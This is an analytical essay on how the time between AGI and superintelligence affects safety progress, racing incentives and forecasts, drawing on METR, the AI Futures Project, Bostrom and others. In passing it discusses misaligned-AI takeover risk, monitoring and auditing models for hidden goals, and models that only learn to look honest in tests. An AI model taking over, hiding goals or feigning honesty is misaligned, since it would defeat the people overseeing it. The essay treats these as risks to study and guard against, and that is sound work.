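# How safety progress and incentives depend on the interval between AGI and superintelligence

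## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all such work. If developers build both, some time will pass between the first and the second, and philosophers and AI researchers have argued since at least 2014 about what depends on the length of that interval. A longer interval might let researchers do more to prevent a catastrophe before superintelligence arrives. The interval's length might also affect how strongly the companies and states developing AI want to continue, and their motivation might in turn affect its length.

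Imagine two worlds in which the same company builds the same AGI on the same day. Superintelligence follows three months later in one world and ten years later in the other.

If superintelligence follows AGI by three months, a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in the first week has about twelve weeks left to understand it, devise a remedy, and check that the remedy still works on successors already more capable than the flawed system. If the interval is ten years, the same researcher can get it wrong several times, and a parliament can pass a law, watch it fail and amend it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the difference by imagining a century of inventions arriving at the usual rate while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This represents a tenfold speed-up for institutions that cannot speed up with it.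 Squeezing ten years of AI progress into three months is a fortyfold speed-up, which by the same arithmetic would leave about 25 minutes a day.

Still, the ten-year world would not necessarily get forty times as much safety work, because AI systems would do some of the research and they do not need to sleep. If they can do years of useful work in a few months, the length of the interval is a poor guide to how much gets done.

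The desire to continue would also differ, though it is harder to say in which direction. If superintelligence comes three months after AGI, a company with a three-month lead over its closest rival would reach superintelligence just as that rival reached AGI. It would therefore have a great deal to lose by stopping, but it may also have the most reason to be frightened. If the interval is ten years, a three-month lead matters little, and a month's delay is a small part of the decade. But ten years is also long enough for companies to earn enormous sums from AGI and for armies to come to depend on it. Either development might make people more eager for the next system, or content with the one they have.

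### Where the interval starts and ends

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is a higher bar than roughly matching humans, so the interval starts later. People who define AGI differently can therefore agree on when every future system will appear and still disagree about how long the interval is. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some of its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. If they were right, the interval has already begun.

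The end of the interval is no better defined than the start. In a 2014 strategy discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord measured from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also suggested an alternative endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The two endpoints could be years apart, since AI may far exceed human capacities long before anyone has built the robots and rewritten the contracts it needs to do that work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) declines to define either AGI or superintelligence precisely, because his argument does not depend on exactly where the lines are drawn. That is reasonable for his purposes, but measuring the interval requires more precise definitions.

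AI can become dangerous before reaching either milestone. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), points out that an AI doesn't need to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

### Safety research, capability research and compute

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, in Pachocki's phrase. He divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to do the task people set it. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles, and acts reasonably on them, when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training. An AI could do well on goal alignment and badly on value alignment, for instance if it pursued an assigned goal by means nobody would have approved.

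Safety research includes alignment, as well as monitoring, testing and securing AI systems. Bostrom notes that it can make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe and can help people learn how dangerous the system is, so that they can better judge whether to deploy it. Capability research, by contrast, expands what systems can do.

Safety research and capability research are hard to separate in practice. Pachocki gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. This was an alignment technique, but it was also key to making the early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, became possible only because capability researchers had built models that reason in words. So a halt to all capability research might also delay some safety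 research, though people disagree about how much.

Safety progress is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, at a given level of capability, that comes from research and precautions. The chance of catastrophe can still rise if capability grows at the same time. Suppose today's system would carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and its successor a 30 percent chance, and that research then halves both figures. Despite that much safety progress, a developer who moves from today's system without the safety improvements to the successor with them raises the chance from 10 percent to 15 percent. The safety yield is the amount of safety progress that one month of research produces.

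Joe Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses safety progress alongside capability restraint, which means holding back from building more powerful systems. Carlsmith wants restraint because safety progress takes time, and developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. The total length of the interval can therefore be misleading. A ten-year interval might still leave developers too little time if nine of the years were quiet and several generations of AI were built in the last one.

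Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models (training compute), run copies of them (inference compute), and test new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the available inference compute was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. At those rates, the number of AI workers that the world can run grows about 25-fold a year.

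This is why recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, gets so much attention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its full form as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point. Its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, but people still chose most of the research directions. Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law as a reason for caution about how fast the process would go. Under this law, the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI made nine tenths of AI research instantaneous and left the last tenth unchanged, research as a whole would go only ten times faster.

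### Pausing and pacing

Developers can lengthen the interval by pausing, which stops capability gains for a time, or by pacing, which slows them. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour. In this analogy, a paced AI industry could still be moving very fast.

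The choice between pausing and slowing down matters even when both give an interval of the same length. If the path from AGI to superintelligence would take eight months at full speed, a four-month pause at the start would extend it to twelve, and so would advancing at two thirds of full speed throughout. With the pause, researchers get four months with one unchanging system and then face the rest at the original pace. With the slowdown, the systems keep changing, but researchers get 50% more time with each one. Which is better depends on where the safety yield is highest.

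### From hazard to probability

An interval of any length carries some danger. The usual way to add up that danger over time is to use the hazard, which is the rate of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard stays at 1 percent per month for a year, the cumulative hazard, H, is the rate multiplied by the time, so H = 0.01 × 12 = 0.12.

The probability of catastrophe within the year is a little less than 12 percent. Each month's danger applies only if the world has come through the months before it, so simply adding the months together counts some cases twice. To get the right figure, cut the year into very short slices. With hazard h, the chance of getting through a slice of length dt is 1 − h·dt. Multiply the chances for all the slices together and, as the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe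 is whatever remains:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For H = 0.12 this comes to 0.113, or about 11 percent. The formula also works when the hazard changes over time, in which case H is the area under the hazard curve. H and P are nearly equal when H is small, but P falls further below H as H grows. An H of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, and an H of 2 gives 86 percent.

Bostrom compares deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of a fatal heart attack is small each day but accumulates over time. Surgery concentrates the risk in a few hours. AI poses both kinds of risk: state hazard, which accumulates while a system of a given capability is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each advance to a more capable system. If a year of state hazard at 1 percent per month is followed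 by a step with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.887 × 0.8 = 0.71, so the total risk is 29 percent.

Waiting has a downside even if AI causes no harm in the meantime, because people go on dying of other things. Bostrom's simplest model gives people now alive 40 more years on average, at a constant death rate of 1/40 per year. At that rate, 0.6 percent of them would die before superintelligence arrives in the three-month world, and 22 percent in the ten-year world. The 22 percent figure is too high to take literally, because a constant rate brings forward deaths that are concentrated in old age. Bostrom also puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 620 million in ten years, or less than a tenth of the world's population.

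### Two dependences

The claim that safety depends on the interval could mean that a longer interval yields more safety progress in total, or that a month at one point in the interval yields more than a month at another. If y(t) is the safety progress made in month t after AGI, the total over T months is the sum of y(t) from the first month to the last, so it depends on both T and how y changes over time. If y is constant, ten years yields forty times as much progress as three months. If most of the progress comes early, as Bostrom expects when he predicts a "safety windfall" once researchers have an AGI to study, three months might yield a good part of what ten years would. If y rises as AI systems become better researchers, the last months yield the most.

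Three months after AGI, superintelligence would be imminent in the world with the short interval but still far off in the world with the long one, so researchers in the two worlds would be studying very different systems. The curve y(t) may therefore change with T, and we cannot assume that a short interval would produce the same results as the beginning of a long one.

Incentives may shift during the interval as developers learn more about the dangers, rivals catch up, and the remaining rewards come nearer. But incentives also affect how long the interval lasts. Bostrom thinks technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine the time until AGI, while any delay after AGI may in some scenarios be more a matter of deliberate choice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that strategists should not take a fast transition as given, since their own decisions may affect how likely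 it is.

The interval's length and developers' behavior can influence each other, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If historians could compare many civilizations and found that those with long intervals had fewer catastrophes, that would not show that the extra time had made them safer. Careful developers might both choose long intervals and avoid catastrophes for other reasons. Expectations can also affect the interval's length. A company that expects a three-month interval may hurry to avoid losing it to a rival, which helps make the interval short.

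### From takeoff speeds to a dispute over slowing down

Much of the early vocabulary for this question comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose fourth chapter discusses how long the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence will last. According to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes for an online reading group on the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These labels never became standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, count a takeoff lasting months as fast, so giving the length in months or years is less ambiguous than using a label.

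Bostrom expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Incentives affect optimization power. If recalcitrance stays the same, doubling the effort halves the interval. Bostrom expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after a "crossover" at which the AI itself supplied most of it. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The reading-group notes question this conclusion, mainly because Bostrom had not shown that extra interest would bring a project close to crossover. The notes also compare funding and progress in renewable energy. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, yet several measures of progress in the technology continued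 in surprisingly straight lines. One technology proves little about AI, but this case shows that more effort need not bring proportionally faster results.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked how long the takeoff should last, rather than how long it would. They favored a slow one, mainly because they expected much more safety work to get done during it.

By 2026 the question had become a practical dispute. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They wanted the means to slow automated AI research, but did not call for anyone to slow down yet. In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later that month Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that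 a year's worth of advances could come within weeks (reported in Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They also listed things that might prevent this, such as limited compute and slow training runs.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in remarks reported by Axios, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters." His objection was that a country that paused would lose the race. He did not dispute that more time would make AI safer, and his objection would hold even if each month of delay made it much safer.

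## How the interval is measured and how long it is expected to last

If a country that pauses loses the race, as Bessent believes, the time left in the race matters. Some people expect superintelligence a few months after AGI. Others expect AGI to make the economy grow a little faster, with nothing that deserves to be called superintelligence. They disagree about how AI research works, but they also use different start and end points for the interval.

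Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, shows how much the expected length of the interval depends on its endpoints. Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. When he counted tasks across the world economy, he gave about even odds that this would take less than three years. When he counted only tasks in AI research and development, his estimate fell to about 30 percent. The estimates differ because he expected AI to automate its own field before the rest of the economy, so an interval measured by AI research tasks starts earlier, when progress is still slower.

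### The milestones forecasters use

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by whether a company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls an AI an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test for a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a company has one at roughly the point where it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

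None of these is AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher could be incompetent at law or medicine, so it might come before AGI. Top-expert-dominating AI is past AGI and close to superintelligence, though it only has to be better than the best experts, not far better. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, counts it as superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, at one point counts even the Superhuman AI Researcher. Google DeepMind's June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* reserves "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organizations of people. A company that had just built a Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore be at the end of the interval, in the middle of it, or not yet at its start, depending on whose definitions are used.

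Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, complains that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it, which makes their intervals between AGI and superintelligence look longer. She would rather measure effects in the physical world, using the number of years' worth of progress that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. A year's worth of progress is the average annual progress in those fields over the past 20 years or so.

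In what Cotra calls a fast takeoff, AI systems improve their own software for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries of progress happen within months, weeks or days. In a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, including the chips, so the world becomes unrecognizable over years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

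In 2023 Davidson estimated the gap between the capability measure and the physical one. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. He thought that even if the AI was aligned, people would need about ten years to go from using it for 20 percent of economic tasks to using it for more than 95 percent.

Mowshowitz lists several more endpoints, including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. This may be the most important endpoint for safety research, because a remedy that researchers finish after it is of no use. It could come before superintelligence and before any visible change in the physical world.

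### Months, capability and effort

Calendar months are the natural unit for parliaments and other institutions that cannot speed up with AI. They are less useful for comparing how much AI changes, since it may change far more in a month after AGI than it did in a month of 2023.

Another way to measure the interval is by how much capability AI gains during it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit called effective compute. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this unit by comparing an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one. The gain is the factor by which developers would have had to multiply their compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. For example, if the later model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, the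 gain is fourfold.

To turn a gain into time, let G be the total gain required and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Then

T = log G / log g

Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 percent automation to 100 percent would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew hundredfold. He thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach hundredfold. The distance from AGI to superintelligence is harder to express as a multiple of effective compute, because there is no superintelligence to compare with.

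Researchers also use indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A one-point gain on such an index may not always mean the same thing. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point has lately sped up software research by a larger factor than it used to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

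A third unit for the interval is a year of research progress at some earlier, mostly human pace. If superintelligence is D such years beyond AGI and research runs at s(t) times the old speed, the interval ends when the area under s(t) reaches D. If D is ten years and research runs at a constant double speed, the interval lasts five years. If the speed starts at double and then doubles every six months, the interval lasts about a year and a half. A safety team working at its old pace would get less than a third as much done in the second case, although the AI systems would have advanced by the same amount.

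### The feedback loop

Whether research keeps speeding up depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, that labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software multiplies research labor by 2^a, that doubling labor multiplies effective research effort by 2^b, and that doubling the total effort so far multiplies software quality by 2^c. If compute stays fixed, each doubling of quality takes less time than the last when a × b × c is above 1, and more time when it is below 1.

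Compute matters for the second number, b, because a company with ten times the researchers but no more chips for their experiments will not get ten times the results. For illustration, let a = 1 and c = 1.5, and let the first doubling take a month. If b = 0.8, the product is 1.2, ten doublings take about seven months, and there is an intelligence explosion. If b = 0.5, the product is 0.75, ten doublings take nearly eighteen months, and there is no intelligence explosion, even though AI is still improving AI.

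Compute will not actually stay fixed. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that it grows by about 180 percent a year, and growth like that can advance AI even if the software feedback loop dies out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers an extreme case in which an AGI never gets any smarter, but the number of copies starts at 1,000 and grows tenfold a year. After five years there would be 100 million copies, sharing what they know and thinking much faster than people, and together they might count as a superintelligence. The same increase would take about three and a half years at the 25-fold annual growth implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures.

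Recursive self-improvement is only one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay Google DeepMind published in November, lists three others: scaling up models and data, finding a new technological paradigm, and getting many agents to coordinate better. The length of the interval would depend on the route. The supply of chips and data limits scaling, while better coordination could come without any new model. A new paradigm could arrive at any time, from the first month after AGI to the thirtieth year.

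### Experiments and judgment

The loop could also slow down because AI systems have to wait for the results of real-world experiments. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares compiling a program, which returns detailed error messages within milliseconds, with the much slower process of ordering a protein from a laboratory. An AI that needs a lot of trial and error to master nanotechnology will be slow at it, however fast it thinks. People who expect a very short interval sometimes assume an AI clever enough to get it right the first time, which would not have this problem. *From AGI to ASI* also lists slow real-world experiments as a bottleneck, along with running out of data and the difficulty of discovering genuinely new concepts.

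Some AI research has a similar problem even though it happens entirely on computers. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but much harder to check whether a new training method produces a model that is better at things people care about, because the model may only have learned to do well on the test. AI systems improve quickly where they can check their results, so they may become excellent at the easily checked parts of research while their judgment about the rest improves more slowly.

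### How fast research is going now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at the loop so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

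METR's main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. The drop might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

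Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well different curves predict data they were not fitted to. Three of four capability metrics sped up relative to a straight line drawn from 2023 onward, but a pair of straight lines fit those three best. This is consistent with a single jump to a faster rate of progress, which reasoning models seem to have caused. A feedback loop that was already strong should make progress keep accelerating, which would bend the curve upward.

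METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

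Tadepalli objects that compute is used for experiments as well as training. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had also given its researchers much more compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to do so. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

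Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated a speed-up of up to twelvefold. He calculates that if it were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of their team's compute, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

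The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was itself a useful research assistant, and the answers leave out whatever it already contributed. Still, the twelvefold figure is hard to believe, and Tadepalli's point about experiment compute is still valid. METR's estimate of the speed of progress is better supported than its guess about the cause. The length of the interval depends on the cause, because a speed-up driven by AI can compound, unlike one from a one-time purchase of chips.

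### The forecasts

In 2023, Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. By AGI he meant AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His main reason was that AGI would provide a huge amount of labor for AI research. He based this estimate on a careful model, before AI did much research.

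In November 2026, METR's findings changed his view of when the interval will start much more than his view of how long it will last. He now thinks AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, and he calls one "far from inevitable." Labor has roughly doubled the pace of research without hitting a compute bottleneck. This rules out the strictest views about such bottlenecks, but they could still slow research later.

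The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more sharply. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Even in his version of the group's model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4 percent. On November 10 all the group's forecasters said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, the gap between them will be less than a year.

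Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Other simple extrapolations range from late 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate. These methods agree fairly well, but several rely on METR's numbers, and if those numbers are wrong, all the estimates based on them will be wrong too.

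In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

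Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one assumption can change a model's results. Bodkin's model, built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, is based on the AI Futures Project's model but splits research taste into transfer and validity. Transfer determines how much of a gain in a small experiment survives when developers run the idea at full scale. Validity determines how much of the measured gain is useful in practice. AI can practice judging transfer because a full-scale run shows whether its prediction was right, but judgments about validity are hard to check.

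Bodkin measures both in standard deviations. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5, it arrives in February 2029. Counting from November 2026, when Bodkin published the model, the wait grows from 7 months to 27. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, so the later date is no better established than the earlier one. Still, forecasters who agree about nearly everything else can differ by 20 months because they assume different rates of improvement in validity, which nobody has measured. When validity improves at a sixth of the rate, the wait becomes only about four times as long, because the other gains keep compounding.

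### Reasons to expect a long interval

Tadepalli suggests that the interval could be longer because, even if Anthropic has a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, that system might lack the data to surpass the best surgeons, negotiators or chemists. Skill at AI research does not supply that data. The argument does not depend on doubts about METR's findings, which cover AI research at one company and are no evidence about this later step. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position. Tom Reed, whom Bodkin cites, goes further and argues that in most fields outside coding, the relevant data will appear only once companies have deployed AI throughout the economy. If so, the interval would last at least as long as deployment, which Davidson expected to take about ten years.

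This is the most serious argument for a long interval, because it could be right even if everything in the METR report is right. It offers less reassurance about danger because, as Pachocki pointed out, an AI does not have to match people at everything to be very dangerous. A better AI researcher might also find a way for an AI to learn from far less data than today's systems need.

*From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind's June paper, predicts gradual progress from AGI to superintelligence, with several routes and several constraints. It gives no date for a plateau and describes predictions of one as "difficult and uncertain."

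Recent history gives some reason to doubt slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, since what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. But these predictions were about the approach to AGI. Nobody can yet score a forecast of the interval itself, and a bottleneck that appears only after AGI would not have affected these results.

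### Hard research and chosen delay

Davidson, Lifland and colleagues, and Bodkin all assume in their dates that nobody deliberately slows down. They are estimating how long the interval would last if developers went as fast as they could.

If Bodkin is right about validity, and the interval between AGI and superintelligence is 20 months longer as a result, that delay would not depend on an agreement that a rival could break, though someone might find a shortcut. AI systems would keep changing throughout. Safety researchers could also face the same obstacle, because it is hard to check whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest in tests.

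Now suppose developers could build top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027 but choose to wait until February 2029. During those 20 months, they could work on safety using AI that was already very good at research and the compute they were no longer using for capability research. But they would have to keep choosing to wait. Any company able to resume could end the delay within days, and the systems it had put off would still be easy to build.

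The real interval may well contain both kinds of time, which makes it harder to tell from its length whether waiting helped. Rivals have a more immediate problem because, from outside, a company that is holding back looks much like one that is stuck. They would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic to tell the difference.

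## Whether a longer interval means more safety progress

A company that holds back needs some reason to think waiting will help. The usual reason is that each month of safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and the larger that stock is when superintelligence arrives, the lower the chance of catastrophe.

Suppose that building superintelligence right after AGI would carry a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and that each month of research removes 5 percent of whatever risk remains. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger of the waiting period itself. After K months' worth of research, the risk is

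R = 0.40 × 0.95^K

This gives a risk of about 29 percent after 6 months, 12 percent after 24 and 2 percent after 60. The risk falls by 18 percentage points in the first year and by less than two in the fifth because there is less left to remove, although researchers learn just as much in both years.

Estimates of the value of extra time vary widely. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under a plan with about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort. If time alone explained the difference, each extra month would cut the remaining risk by about 2 percent. But the ten-year plan also assumes close international cooperation and heavy spending on safety, so time can't explain the whole difference.

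A commenter on the essay *A note about differential technological development* expected much less. They considered the period between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and strong superintelligence arriving, and guessed that each doubling of it might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Going from three months to ten years is a little over five doublings, so it would be worth roughly 3 to 5 percent. Another participant replied that the period would probably be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. All of these figures are personal judgments.

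### The argument from time

The case for a longer interval rests on three premises:

1. A longer interval gives researchers more time to work on safety.
2. With more time, they learn more.
3. What they learn still applies to the stronger systems that come later.

If all of these are true, people will know more when they reach superintelligence, and the chance of catastrophe will be lower.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made an early version of this argument in 2014. They thought safety research was nearsighted then, because nobody knew what form AGI would take and specific work might turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have some years with a much better idea of what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. They expected an even bigger gain from an increase in the amount of research. Once AGI was plainly close, society might support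 safety work at least as strongly as work on climate change, and researchers might do hundreds of times as much as before.

From this they concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slow one. But they also concluded that safety researchers should generally aim their current work at fast takeoffs, because people will do plenty of safety work in a slow takeoff anyway, so one more contribution will matter little.

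Under the formula above, one extra month's worth of research before AGI lowers the final risk by 1.7 percentage points if the interval lasts three months, but by less than 0.1 points if it lasts five years. The comparison would change if a fast takeoff were hopeless no matter how well people had prepared, since work aimed at it would then be wasted. But nobody understands the difficulty of alignment well enough to be confident that a fast takeoff is hopeless.

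Cotton-Barratt and Ord also noted that the two goals can conflict. An AI modeled on the brain would probably be hard to understand and control, which makes it a bad design for a fast takeoff. But because it is hard to understand, it may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They favored slow takeoffs enough to suggest that such designs might be preferable. Similarly, they worried that warnings about the power of recursive self-improvement could tempt people to try it.

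### Time with each generation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the argument to each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before its successor arrives. They learn less at every level of capability, so they reach every later level knowing less. In the invented example, doubling the speed cuts a two-year interval to one year and raises the remaining risk from 12 percent to 22 percent.

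Their argument also answers an objection they raise themselves, that slowing AI down would slow alignment research too, because researchers seem to need frontier AI both to study and to help with the work. At half speed, researchers may well have weaker systems to work with in any given year, and might know less by the end of it. But the danger depends on which systems people have built, not on the date, so what matters is how much researchers know when AI reaches a given level of capability. At half speed, they will have had twice as long to work with each system before that point.

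More time can also make the same knowledge more useful. Much safety research is meant to show how dangerous a system is, by testing it for dangerous abilities, auditing it for hidden goals or forecasting what its successors will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from Carlsmith in which development is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range that developers know how to handle. An evaluation showing that the next system will fall outside that range protects people only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may go on despite the danger.

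Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention precautions that are not research: keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, reaching a US-Chinese agreement that would give the loser of the AI race no reason to start a war, and preventing competition from gradually moving power from people to AI. They grant that AI can help with political deliberation, but think it implausible that technical progress alone would solve such problems. Legislatures and the public need time to debate these problems, and they need information that competing companies have reason to keep secret.

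### Whether the extra time goes to safety

A longer interval gives capability researchers more time as well. A company that devotes 20 percent of its research to safety for one year does twice as much safety work as a company that devotes 5 percent for two years. So a longer interval could yield less safety progress if developers devoted a smaller share of their research to safety.

Developers might spend most of a longer interval on capabilities rather than safety. The economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a company going at full speed uses half its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety. OpenAI once promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce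 competition gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labor into capabilities and into fending off rivals.

Even a careful company may not have enough time for safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible leading company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to slow down for several months. Under that plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is still "arguably the most likely outcome." The roadmap also predicts that real companies will do worse and scale up their systems too quickly.

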